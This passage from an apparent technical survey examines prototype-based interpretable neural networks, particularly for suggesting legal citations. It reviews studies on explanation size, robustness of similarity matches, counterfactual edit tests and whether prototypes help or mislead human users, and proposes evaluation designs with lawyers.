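| CUB200 (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The average is above ten on every collection except MNIST. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all explanations listing a fixed ten prototypes are misleading for these networks. The averages don't quite support "nearly all". On Stanford Cars, for example, correctly classified images needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so many of them may have needed ten or fewer. But bird photographs require 239 prototypes on average, more than anyone could read, and Soria and colleagues accept that explanations of this size are hardly interpretable.

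Explanations are long partly because the prototypes are treated as independent, and using the distances between prototypes can shorten them. If an input lies close to prototype A, and A lies far from prototype B, the input can't be close to B. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the input to B is at least the difference between its distance to A and the distance from A to B, and at most their sum. On CIFAR-10, using these limits cut the average explanation from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7. The method worked much less well when the network compared many patches of each image. On CUB200, which has 49 patches per image, the average explanation contained 10,653 patch-prototype pairs.

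The number of prototypes needed to account for a decision also depends on the design of the final layer. In a follow-up, *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) applied the original procedure to five designs on CUB200. The average number needed ranged from 314 for the original design to 18 for PIP-Net, whose class weights are never negative and are mostly zero. A prototype with zero weight for a class can't change that class's score, so the procedure has fewer possibilities to exclude. PIP-Net's advantage was smaller on Oxford Flowers, where it needed 135 prototypes and the original design needed 199.

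### Explanation size as a sign of error

Wrongly classified images needed longer lists of prototypes than correctly classified ones in all six collections where the two could be compared. If this held for citations, a lawyer could treat an unusually long list as a reason to distrust a suggestion.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar pattern when counting pixels. Their explanation is a set of pixels that keeps the prediction fixed however the other pixels change within a small range. For handwritten digits, it averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. They trained a simple classifier to detect errors from the explanation's size and the network's confidence. The classifier was right 82% of the time on digits and 73% on traffic signs, compared with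 about 50% for guessing.

The link appears much weaker on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) found that wrong classifications needed pixel sets only 2.6% larger than correct ones, after allowing for differences between models. The methods differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but size isn't a reliable sign of error in every setting.

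Explanation size may also duplicate information in the probability that a citation model already reports for each provision. When the predicted class has a narrow lead, the procedure has to fix more prototypes to keep it ahead. Before showing explanation size as a warning, developers should check whether it separates right from wrong suggestions that have similar probabilities.

### A sufficiency check for citations

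The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks are the closest of the seven to the legal model of Luo and colleagues, because they also have one embedding per input. The legal model's decision is simpler because it considers each provision separately, while an image network has to rule out every other class, which means 199 other species on CUB200. A suggestion of § 1988 is therefore secure if its total can't fall to zero, where the probability is 0.5.

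Each provision also has at most six prototypes. If the class weights connected § 1988 only to its own six, listing them all would always be sufficient. But Luo and colleagues feed every similarity score into one final layer and mention no such restriction, so with 45 labels, up to 264 prototypes belonging to other provisions could affect § 1988. If each of the 264 had a weight of only −0.01 and could have a similarity score as high as 1.39, together they could lower the total by about 3.7, which is more than the entire score of 3.5 in the earlier fee request.

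The next table is an illustration with invented numbers. It reuses the four prototypes from that request, in the version with no negative weights and a constant of −3. That version suggests § 1988 but not § 1404. The weights for § 1988 are 0.5 for its passage and 2 for its text. The weights for § 1404 are 0.5 for its passage and 1 for its text. Each row adds the prototype with the next highest similarity score.

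| Prototype added | Similarity score | Lowest possible total for § 1988 | Highest possible total for § 1404 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage citing § 1988 | 3.58 | −1.21 | 2.37 |
| Passage citing § 1404 | 2.20 | −1.21 | 0.30 |
| Text of § 1988 | 1.39 | 1.56 | −0.51 |
| Text of § 1404 | 1.02 | 1.56 | −0.88 |

In the first row, the text of § 1988 could have a similarity score of zero, which would leave a total of 1.79 − 3 = −1.21. The two § 1404 prototypes could together score as high as 3.58, for a total of 1.79 + 3.58 − 3 = 2.37. Neither decision is certain until the third row.

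The list for § 1988 can omit the § 1404 passage, which has no weight for that provision. Two prototypes remain, and removing either would break the guarantee. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), a study of linear models, distinguishes explanations like this, from which nothing can be removed, from the smallest possible explanation, which is generally harder to find. The smallest is easy to find here because no weight is negative, so an unlisted prototype can't lower the total. The software can therefore list the largest contributions until they outweigh the constant. The statute's text and the remaining passage contribute 2.77 + 1.79 = 4.56, which is more than 3, and neither is enough alone.

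Distances can shorten the list again. The draft lies about 0.45 from the § 1988 passage. If that passage lies 0.8 from the text of § 1988, the draft is at most 0.45 + 0.8 = 1.25 from the text, so the text contributes at least 1.99. The total is at least 1.79 + 1.99 − 3 = 0.78, so the passage alone is sufficient.

That explanation is as short as possible, but it omits the statute, which contributed the most. Developers should therefore use sufficiency to set the minimum length of the list and contribution to choose what goes on it. Showing the combined value of the unlisted prototypes is simpler and always accounts for the full score. The sufficiency check instead lets the lawyer see whether the listed examples would be enough to produce the suggestion on their own.

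### Contributions from individual training cases

Prototypes are a small selection from the training data. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, instead divide a decision among all the training cases, using an ordinary network with no prototype layer. They keep the trained network's embeddings fixed and fit a linear model that predicts the payoff of each possible action. The fitted margin between actions a and b for a new input x is a sum over the training cases:

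margin = Σ αᵢ(x) · (rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b))

Here rᵢ(a) is the payoff of action a in case i. The coefficient αᵢ(x) equals φ(xᵢ)ᵀG⁻¹φ(x), where φ(x) is the embedding of input x and G is the sum of φ(xⱼ)φ(xⱼ)ᵀ over all training cases. Each term in the margin is one case's contribution. In the experiments, Yan and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of G to keep the calculation stable.

One of Yan and colleagues' networks chooses between low, medium and high bids in an electricity market, after training on 13,432 cases. For one input, the low bid beats the medium bid by 7.99. They display three cases that support the low bid and three that oppose it. These six add up to −0.70, so a reader who saw only them would expect the medium bid to win. The thousands of cases not shown contribute 8.70.

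For a citation model, the payoff could be 1 for training passages that cite § 1988 and 0 for the rest. Developers could then see how much of the support comes from passages that never became prototypes. Yan and colleagues tested the method only on small networks, using numerical data and payoffs they constructed, so its value for legal text is unknown.

The contributions also describe the fitted linear model, which can disagree with the network. Yan and colleagues prove that the two models choose the same action whenever the fitted margin is more than twice the largest difference between their scores. This condition held for 95.5% of inputs in the bidding task, 91.9% in a task based on income data and 79.9% in one on credit default.

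A large contribution can come from a case that isn't similar to the input. All 250 bidding inputs that Yan and colleagues examined had some negative coefficients, and about 44% of the coefficients were negative. A case with a negative coefficient can support the low bid because the low bid did worse than the medium bid in that case. A large contribution also doesn't show that the decision depended on having that case in the training data. When Yan and colleagues removed the ten strongest supporting cases and refitted the linear model, they found no clear difference from removing ten at random. So if an opinion contributed heavily to a suggestion of § 1988, a lawyer couldn't conclude that the model would have left the provision out without that opinion.

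## Testing what the model treats as similar

An explanation can identify the right prototypes and their correct contributions without showing the lawyer what the matched texts have in common. For example, the excerpt that Luo and colleagues print from the car manufacturers' fee opinion begins with the type of document and the judge's name before reaching the request for fees. Any of these details could affect where the encoder places the passage.

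### When the model and the reader disagree

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in the bird network of Chen and colleagues. People often explain a judgment by pointing to a similar example, but this works only if both people find the examples similar for the same reasons. If a network and its user judge similarity differently, the user would have to interpret the network's embeddings, which nobody can do. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore require that two image patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. They found that the network sometimes treated patches as similar when they look different to people, and as different when they look similar to people.

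In the first experiment, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in a new photograph. After the researchers added noise too faint for a person to see, the network found the same prototype on the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity score. It still named the right species. They then tried to move any of the five strongest matches in each of 200 correctly classified photographs, and succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93% with another. Training the networks to resist such noise reduced these figures to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

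The second experiment used JPEG compression, which leaves faint artefacts in an image. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. The network then matched compressed test photographs to prototypes in places that looked sensible. For the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person, the scores dropped sharply and different prototypes ranked first. The network was using the artefacts to help judge similarity, but the explanation did not show this.

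The printed examples of falling scores were selected from the successes, so accuracy is better evidence of how widespread the effect was. One network's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 44.8% when none of the test photographs were compressed. If its accuracy stayed at about 80% on the species whose images had never been compressed, the network must have recognised only about 9% of the photographs of the other species.

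Hoffmann and colleagues say that these networks usually make decisions people can understand, and they describe their paper as a call for caution, not a rejection of prototypes. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, read it the same way. Hoffmann and colleagues don't find the noise result very surprising, since neural networks are known to be vulnerable to this kind of noise. They consider the compression result more important in practice, because training data often come from several sources. Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, made the matches more stable but didn't fully solve the problem.

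*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) found that a bird classifier was still 85% accurate with prototypes taken from photographs of cars.

Legal data also come from many sources. Luo and colleagues collected opinions from 1,276 jurisdictions, each with its own headings and phrasing. Most opinions that cite the bankruptcy provision § 523(a) probably come from bankruptcy courts. Their house style could act like the compression artefacts, lowering the score of a lawyer's draft on the same issue just because it isn't written like an opinion. Keeping only the sentences around each citation removes many headings, but the judge's name in the fee opinion shows that some remain.

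### Changing one trait at a time

One way to find out what a match depends on is to change the input and see how far the similarity score falls. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, did this with the same bird network. They altered the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of a photograph and computed

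importance = similarity score before the change − similarity score after it

A large drop means the match depended on that trait. To describe a prototype in general, they averaged the drops over all training photographs, giving more weight to those that already resembled the prototype. A plain average would make every trait look unimportant, because most photographs don't contain the feature.

Some prototypes responded to features other than the ones they appear to show. The score for a prototype that appears to show webbed feet depended mainly on hue, and the photographs of other species that matched it best had red feet. Another prototype, which seems to show a red eye, responded to dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of a white pelican look nearly alike to a person, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

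Nauta and colleagues adjusted the five changes so that each moved the images' embeddings by the same average distance. Otherwise hue might have seemed important only because they had changed it more. They also kept the changes modest, since a network can behave erratically on images unlike those it was trained on. It is less clear how stable the importance scores are. They state that scores from training and test photographs don't differ significantly, but they report tiny p-values, which would normally indicate a difference.

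The method carries over to a legal prototype, with facts, wording and names in place of colour and shape. In law, it makes more sense to keep the number of changed words equal across edits. Adjusting the edits to move the embedding equally would be a mistake, because the test should detect when changing a decisive fact barely moves the embedding.

### Masking the statute's own words

Luo and colleagues ran the only published test of this kind on a legal prototype network, a masking experiment. They used a statistical keyword extractor to pick 20 words or two-word phrases from a provision's text, and replaced those keywords in the input with a mask token. For comparison, they masked a random 15% of the input's tokens. The table gives macro-F1 and then micro-F1 for the model with both precedent and provision terms.

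| Input | 20 labels, mostly procedural | 45 non-procedural labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 73.2 / 73.4 | 65.9 / 71.4 |
| Provision keywords masked | 42.5 / 52.4 | 57.7 / 63.6 |
| Random 15% masked | 73.7 / 74.8 | 68.7 / 72.2 |

Masking keywords lowered macro-F1 by 30.7 points on the 20 labels but only 8.2 on the 45. On the 20 labels, macro-F1 also fell further than micro-F1, which suggests that performance dropped most on the less common provisions. Luo and colleagues see this as further evidence that passages citing procedural rules share more vocabulary with the cited rule than passages citing substantive rules do. They add that a citation predictable from keywords is trivial for a lawyer, which would explain the experts' low ratings. Random masking slightly improved results, which they attribute to the removal of spurious noise.

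The large drop shows that the model relies on those words, at least for procedural rules, but not that procedural rules depend on their wording more than substantive ones do, because Luo and colleagues didn't match the amount of text they masked. Phrases from § 1404 such as "district court" and "civil action" appear throughout court opinions, so masking them may remove far more of a passage than masking the technical terms of a substantive statute. Random masking is also a weak baseline. Encoders of this type are trained to predict hidden words, usually about 15% of a text, so they still work well with gaps at that rate.

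The experiment also doesn't show what the prototypes contribute, because Luo and colleagues didn't mask the input of a model without them. An ordinary classifier might rely on "prevailing party" just as heavily. It is unclear from the description whether they masked the text during training or only at the final test. If they masked it during training, the model could learn from the remaining words, and the drop measures how much information the keywords carry. If they masked it only at the final test, part of the drop may come from the model's unfamiliarity with masked text. The 2.8-point gain from random masking on the 45 labels may be chance, since it too comes from a single run.

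A better version of the test would train one model with prototypes and one without, then test each on text with the keywords masked and on text with the same number of equally common words masked. If masking the keywords lowers the prototype model's F1 by 20 points more than masking the matched words does, and lowers the ordinary model's by only 5 points more, the prototype model depends more on statutory wording. Researchers should also record the similarity scores. Luo and colleagues report only F1, which doesn't show whether masking made the passages less similar to the text of the statute, the precedent prototypes or both.

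### Small edits to ordinary text

A prototype network might be less sensitive to wording than an ordinary classifier, since it compares a text with whole examples. *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) tested this on film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries, using small changes, such as synonyms and misspellings, meant to cause misclassification without changing the meaning. On film reviews, the most effective substitutions overturned 99.9% of the correct classifications by BERT, a standard encoder. With a prototype layer added to BERT, the figure was 79.8%.

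That advantage depends on the settings. On a fixed collection of edited texts, the prototype networks did better than ordinary ones in 93.7% of the comparisons when Sourati and colleagues used the best settings, but in only 31.2% when they averaged over all settings. They also chose the best settings using the same measure of robustness they reported, which favours the prototype networks. Training an ordinary model on edited examples gave better results than adding prototypes in 71.2% of the comparisons.

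Pulling texts tightly around the prototypes made the networks less robust. The legal model's loss contains similar terms, so giving them more weight to get neater clusters could make its suggestions more sensitive to wording. The coefficients in the two studies aren't directly comparable, and nobody has tested for this effect on legal text.

Sourati and colleagues also compared the prototypes the network used before and after an edit. In an entry on a Latvian American professor, they replaced "professor emerita" with "poet and scholar". The network still classified the entry as being about a person, but one of its two main prototypes changed from a person to a creative work. A test that recorded only predictions would have missed this change.

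In another entry, an edit changed "saint" to "street". The network switched to two place prototypes and classified the Welsh saint as a place. Sourati and colleagues count this as an error, but the edit changed the meaning, so the network's response was partly reasonable. They had checked their edits with another embedding model, which gave an average similarity of 0.97 between original and edited texts. That check can miss changes that matter in law, where one word may determine whether a statute applies.

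*Prototype Transformer* (2026), a later study, builds prototypes into a language model and tests it separately on noise that preserves meaning and on changes of gender, negation or number, which alter it. It also measures whether the model's stability comes from the prototypes or from pathways that bypass them, and finds that the prototypes contribute overall. A legal test also needs both kinds of edit, because a model whose output never changes would look perfectly robust if tested only on edits that preserve meaning.

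### Decisive facts in criminal cases

The closest legal evidence comes from studies of charge prediction, in which a model reads the facts of a criminal case and names the offence. The models in these studies have no prototype layer, but their encoders are similar to those used in legal prototype networks.

An, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, edited 200 Chinese cases of forcible seizure to say that the defendant was armed, which turns the offence into robbery. BERT kept the original charge in 14.5% of the cases when the weapon was a knife and in 88% when it was a baton. Lawformer, an encoder trained on Chinese legal cases, kept it in 48% of the cases with a knife and 84% with a baton. BERT had evidently learned to associate robbery with knives rather than with weapons in general. If the test had used only knives, BERT would have appeared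 to apply the rule.

In a second experiment, An and colleagues deleted every sentence about one required element of the crime. Lawformer still predicted the same charge 71.2% of the time without the sentences on the defendant's conduct, and 88% of the time without those on the defendant's mental state. Its estimated probability of innocence rose, but rarely by enough for it to predict innocence. This may be partly because the researchers found only 462 innocent cases to add to the data, so the models had few examples to learn from. Lawformer's 91% accuracy on unedited cases did not reveal the problem.

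*PROSE* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) extended this approach to 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 Chinese charges. The two cases in a pair differ in one legally decisive condition, so the charge holds in one and fails in the other. Wang and colleagues found that current language models may return a guilty verdict for both. They measure both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, because a model could stop convicting innocent defendants simply by convicting less often.

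They also tried to correct wrong guilty verdicts by shifting a model's internal state in a direction learned from pairs it had judged correctly. In one model, this could reverse 71% to 83% of the wrong verdicts they tested, depending on the type of legal condition. But the same shifts weakened the correct guilty verdicts in the matching cases. Anyone who adjusts a citation model to respond more strongly to a decisive fact should therefore also check how it handles the unedited passage.

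Wang and colleagues also built cases that omit inessential details but keep enough evidence for the charge, to make sure that a model wasn't just reacting to shorter text. A citation test that deletes facts needs the same control.

### An edit test for legal passages

For citation prediction, a decisive fact is one that changes which provision the passage should cite, whether or not it affects who wins. If an edit changes the party requesting fees in a civil rights suit from the winner to the loser, the model should keep suggesting § 1988, because a judge who denies the request will still cite that section.

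Starting with passages that the model handles correctly, a lawyer can write four kinds of variant:

- **A decisive fact changes.** The original provision no longer applies. It helps to write both a common and an unusual version, like the knife and the baton.
- **Only the wording changes.** *perturber* (2026) offers a catalogue of 68 named edits that preserve meaning, so that different studies can use the same ones. Legal synonyms still need a lawyer, because "fee" and "cost" can have different legal consequences.
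- **Names or courts change.** One federal district court can replace another. A state court can't always do so, because § 1404, for example, covers transfers between federal districts.
- **An irrelevant detail changes**, with about as many altered words as in the other edits. This shows how far the scores move after any edit at all.

A second lawyer, who hasn't seen the model's output, should then decide which provision each variant calls for. That would catch mistakes like the one that turned a saint into a street. For every variant, the software records the prediction, the leading prototypes and their contributions. After a decisive change, the contributions of the § 1988 prototypes should fall, and if the correct provision is on the model's list, the contributions of its prototypes should rise. After a change of wording or names, the leading prototypes should stay the same, with similar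 contributions.

The test should score cases in pairs. A model passes only if it suggests the provision for the original and drops it for the variant with the decisive change, so a model that always suggests § 1988 scores zero. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), which changes one attribute at a time in records of court proceedings, finds that the number of a defendant's earlier cases has the largest effect on predictions and protected demographic attributes the smallest. The largest average shift in probability is only 0.0032, which could reflect tiny effects in every case or substantial effects in a few. A test of names should therefore report the largest individual shifts as well as the average.

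The following example uses invented numbers and the earlier fee request, in the version with no negative weights and a constant of −3. The woman's lawyer wrote that the city's officer arrested her without cause and that, as the prevailing party, she asks for a reasonable attorney's fee. The first edit replaces the arrest with the city's failure to pay her overtime, so her claim for fees now belongs under 29 U.S.C. § 216(b), which covers suits over unpaid wages. The second rewords the request to say that she "won her case and wants the city to pay what her lawyer reasonably charged". The third changes the names of the woman, the city and the federal district.

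| Version | Should the model suggest § 1988? | Contribution of the § 1988 passage | Contribution of the text of § 1988 | Probability of § 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 1.79 | 2.77 | 0.83 |
| Arrest becomes unpaid overtime | No | 1.61 | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Fee request in other words | Yes | 0.98 | 1.62 | 0.40 |
| New names and court | Yes | 1.25 | 2.77 | 0.74 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model wrongly keeps § 1988 for the overtime suit and wrongly drops it when the lawyer avoids the statute's vocabulary. The match evidently depends much more on the language of fee requests than on the type of claim. The third edit doesn't change the suggestion, but it removes about 30% of the passage's contribution, so part of the match came from the names or the court. Changing the names and the court separately would show which.

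The explanation of the original suggestion doesn't show any of this. The screen shows a fee award in a civil rights case beside a fee request in a civil rights case, which looks like an excellent match. For the overtime suit, it would show the same award with nearly the same contribution.

Running the same variants through a classifier without prototypes would help locate the fault. If that classifier also predicts § 1988 for the overtime suit, the encoder or the training data is probably responsible, and changing the prototypes alone may not help. If only the prototype model fails, its loss terms are the first thing to examine, especially the pull towards the statute's wording.

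### Highlighting the matched words

Developers could highlight the words that produced a match. The legal model of Luo and colleagues doesn't directly identify those words, because it compares one embedding of the whole input with each prototype. Developers would have to estimate each word's effect, for instance by deleting words and measuring how the similarity score changes, and then check the estimate. A model that compares parts of sentences, like that of Nareti and colleagues, can at least show which part it compared.

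In the fee request, accurate highlighting would mark "prevailing party" and "attorney's fee" and leave the arrest unmarked. An attentive lawyer might notice that the type of claim seems to play no role. But highlighting only shows where a match is, not which property of the words matters. Similarly, Nauta and colleagues point out that a box around a beak in an image doesn't show whether its colour or its shape mattered. Some influences, such as compression artefacts spread across a photograph or a court's general style, also have no clear location.

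The same words can also have different legal effects. An and colleagues describe a model that had learned to connect "did not pay back money" with misappropriation of funds. Failing to return the money helps to establish that offence only if it happens before the investigation begins, but an explanation that highlights the phrase would look convincing whenever it happened.

Another remedy is to show several examples for each prototype. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does this for images, so a user can see, for instance, that all the matching patches are the same shade of blue. Its networks were about as accurate as those that show only one example. If the examples for § 1988 were five fee awards from five different courts, the match would be less likely to depend on a particular judge's name. But if all five came from civil rights suits, they would share both the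 type of claim and the vocabulary of fees, and only an edit like the overtime variant could separate their effects.

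## Testing whether prototypes help people judge a prediction

Luo and colleagues expect lawyers to catch the model's mistakes. They reason that the system is safer to use because, if a suggested provision doesn't fit the argument, a lawyer can compare the passage with other available citations or discard the suggestion. Their study didn't test this. Legal experts rated the relevance of four citations but never had to decide whether to accept a suggestion.

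A prototype can also make a mistake harder to catch. In the overtime suit above, the model wrongly suggests § 1988 and displays a fee award that resembles the lawyer's request. Seeing the award may remove any doubt she had about the suggestion. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, uses the term overreliance for accepting incorrect output from an AI system. A study can distinguish help from overreliance only if it includes wrong predictions and reports the results for them separately.

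### Recognising propaganda

Das and colleagues ran the user study closest to the legal task, because it also involved judging text. Online workers in the United States read sentences from news articles and said whether each contained propaganda. Some workers also saw five training sentences, which represented the five prototypes that the software ranked as most influential. The model had classified ten of the 20 test sentences correctly and ten incorrectly, and the researchers warned workers that it was wrong half of the time. They collected 540 responses.

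Workers with no help were right 59% of the time. Those who saw five random training sentences were right 44% of the time, so irrelevant examples lowered accuracy. When the model was wrong, workers who saw its examples were right 38% of the time, and those who also saw its prediction were right 26% of the time. When the model was right, workers who saw both its examples and its prediction were right 84% of the time.

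The researchers simulated models of different accuracy, including ones that were always right or always wrong. They sorted the workers' answers afterwards by whether the model had classified the sentence correctly, then sampled them in different proportions. At a simulated accuracy of 75%, workers who saw examples and predictions scored 67%. This is close to the weighted average of their scores when the model was always wrong (26%) and always right (84%), which is 0.25 × 26 + 0.75 × 84 = 69.5%. By the same calculation, workers do better with this help than with none once the model is right about 57% of the time.

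The workers were poor at telling when to trust the model. They agreed with it on 84% of the sentences it got right and on up to 74% of those it got wrong. They scored 67%, but would have scored 75% if they had always copied the model's answer.

It is less clear how much of this the examples caused. No group saw the prediction without examples. The sentences also differ between the extremes, and Das and colleagues don't report unaided accuracy separately for the ten sentences that the model got wrong. If those sentences were also hard for people, part of the fall from 59% to 26% would have happened anyway. The software also chose the examples by distance, ignoring the class weights, so better-chosen examples might have had a different effect.

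A second task measured simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's output from the explanation. Workers were right 50% of the time with the network's examples and 43.3% with random ones, while guessing among the five options would score 40%. One of the options was "I have no idea", which workers chose 8% of the time with the network's examples and 23.3% with random ones. When workers made a prediction, they were right about 54% of the time with the network's examples and 56% with random ones. The network's examples seem to have made people more willing to answer without improving their answers.

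### Judging matches between images

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested the bird network of Chen and colleagues and ProtoTree, a related design that sends a photograph down a decision tree by checking for one prototype at each branch. Fifty online participants did each task. They saw the prototypes and the matching parts of the photograph, but no species names, so they couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

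When participants saw one prediction at a time, they believed 73.2% of the bird network's correct predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, since people tended to find a prediction convincing once they had an explanation for it. They didn't include a group without explanations, arguing that its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether prototypes made people more likely to believe wrong predictions.

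In another task, participants saw explanations for four candidate species and picked the one they thought was correct. They were right 54.5% of the time with the bird network and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. The networks had classified all of these photographs correctly. When Kim and colleagues tested wrong predictions with two methods that highlight parts of the image, participants' accuracy fell from 71.2% to 26.4% with one and from 45.6% to 32.0% with the other. Accuracy with the prototype networks would probably also have been lower on wrong predictions.

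Participants still liked having explanations. For a low-risk use, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate, on average, before they would switch to it. For a high-risk use, they wanted it to be 10.9% more accurate. So if a lawyer likes prototypes, that is only weak evidence that they help her.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings, which they interpret differently, and for hiding the similarity scores that the networks use. They asked online workers simpler questions about six prototype networks and three image collections. For the best network, workers accepted 95% of the prototypes as clear pictures of a relevant feature, but they saw the claimed similarity between prototype and photograph in only 43% of the matches, and the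 other networks did worse.

Workers nevertheless predicted the output of most of these networks very well, reaching 96% for the bird network. They saw its ten most active prototypes, each with a relative similarity score and a number standing for its species, so they could find the answer by counting species numbers and comparing scores, without judging the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the ten most active prototypes gave the same result as the full set. For ProtoPool, a network whose prototypes can each belong to several classes, only 12% of decisions met that condition, and even then workers predicted just 49% of its outputs.

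A legal display that shows a provision and a contribution beside each prototype would have the same weakness, because a lawyer could predict the suggestion by adding up the contributions without reading the passages.

### Tests with medical professionals

Experts may recognise similarities that online workers miss. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist judged 20 of 30 matched image regions to be clinically similar to their prototypes. This result can't be compared directly with the 43% above because it comes from only one expert and different images. Seeing a similarity is also easier than deciding whether the prediction is right.

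In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) had eight medical workers, none of them specialists in reading brain recordings, classify the same 100 recordings with and without a model's help, two weeks apart. Half had the help first. Their average accuracy was 47% alone and 71% with the model. The help consisted of a matching prototype and a chart of the model's predicted probabilities, so users could have improved just by following the chart.

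Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured the effect of prototypes separately from the effect of the prediction itself. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and its prototypes. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the prototypes added. The second improvement wasn't statistically significant, and practice could explain some of it because the prototypes always came last.

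Individual results varied widely around the average. Six clinicians did better with prototypes than with the estimate alone, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. One clinician who did worse said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Confidence rose slightly across the group.

Nicolson and colleagues define reliance as a clinician moving her estimate towards the model's. It is overreliance if the model's estimate was worse than her original one. Underreliance is failing to move when the model's estimate was better. When clinicians were shown prototypes, underreliance was more than twice as common as overreliance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, and the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates. Measuring only overreliance would have missed the main problem.

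*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest sign of overreliance among professionals. Six radiologists judged whether lung nodules were malignant in 36 cases, half of which came with a wrong prediction. They saw the prediction alone, with scores for traits such as roundness, or with both scores and prototype images. The radiologists were most accurate with prototypes when the model was right, but least accurate with them when it was wrong. Scores alone made little difference to their accuracy when the model was wrong. Their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise with the amount of explanation they saw.

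The study is small, with only six wrong predictions for each type of display. Each type also used different nodules, so the prototypes may have been shown with harder cases. The radiologists worked from a single flat image instead of their usual three-dimensional software, which Gallée and colleagues think may have made them easier to influence.

Gallée and colleagues note that few studies in medical imaging go beyond asking a single expert for an opinion. Outside medicine, *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two groups of 25 people and found that seeing prototypes helped people anticipate the failures of a program driving a simulated car. The comparison group saw no explanation, so the benefit might have come from seeing any examples at all. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested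 written explanations from a language model. People relied on the AI more when the explanations were neutral or mildly persuasive than when they saw only the prediction, but their accuracy didn't change significantly.

### Why lawyers may respond differently

No published study seems to have tested prototype explanations with lawyers. Lawyers have a major advantage over the people in these studies because they can look up the authority. A lawyer who opens § 1988 will find a list of the civil rights laws it covers and see that the law on unpaid overtime isn't on it, whereas a radiologist can't learn from another patient's scan whether a nodule is malignant. Lawyers also practise distinguishing cases, or finding the difference that makes an earlier decision inapplicable, so they may be better than online workers at resisting a superficial match.

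People may not check a citation even when they can. In a survey of Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that 52.6% only sometimes cross-check an AI system's output. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that judges and lawyers are particularly prone to overreliance on AI because they may see it as faster and more impartial than people, but it doesn't test this experimentally.

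*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) argues for prototypes on the psychological grounds that people naturally reason by similarity, as doctors do when they compare a patient with a typical case of a disease. Lawyers who argue from precedent do much the same. But this habit could also make a bad suggestion more persuasive, since an opinion with similar facts is what a lawyer hopes to find.

The text of a provision and a passage that cites it may therefore have opposite effects on a lawyer's judgment. In the overtime suit, reading the full text of § 1988 makes the mistake easier to notice, while reading the fee award makes it harder. Neither can show which provisions the model left out, and a lawyer who sees three well-illustrated suggestions may stop looking for a fourth.

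### A test with lawyers

In a suitable test, each lawyer would read passages with the citations masked and name the provisions she would cite. She could open any authority at any time, and the software would record whether she did. Different passages would come with different amounts of help:

| What the lawyer sees | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The passage alone | Measures unaided accuracy |
| The passage and the model's suggestion | Shows the effect of the suggestion |
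| The suggestion and random training passages that cite the suggested provision | Shows the effect of seeing any relevant examples |
| The suggestion and the model's prototypes, with their contributions | Shows the effect of the prototypes themselves |

Random passages that cite the same provision are a stricter comparison than the propaganda study's random sentences, which could be irrelevant to the question. If enough lawyers took part, another version could add the leading prototypes for the runner-up provision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites evidence that explanations for an alternative answer reduce overreliance. Separate versions for statutory text and for earlier passages would show which helps lawyers notice mistakes.

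The set could have 48 passages, 36 with a correct suggestion and 12 with a wrong one. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, a study of eye disease, also chose its cases so that its model's accuracy was 75%. Fixing the accuracy in advance avoids resampling the answers later. The wrong suggestions should include both obvious errors and near misses like the overtime suit. Two lawyers who aren't taking part should decide which citations are acceptable, since the court's own choice may not be the only good one.

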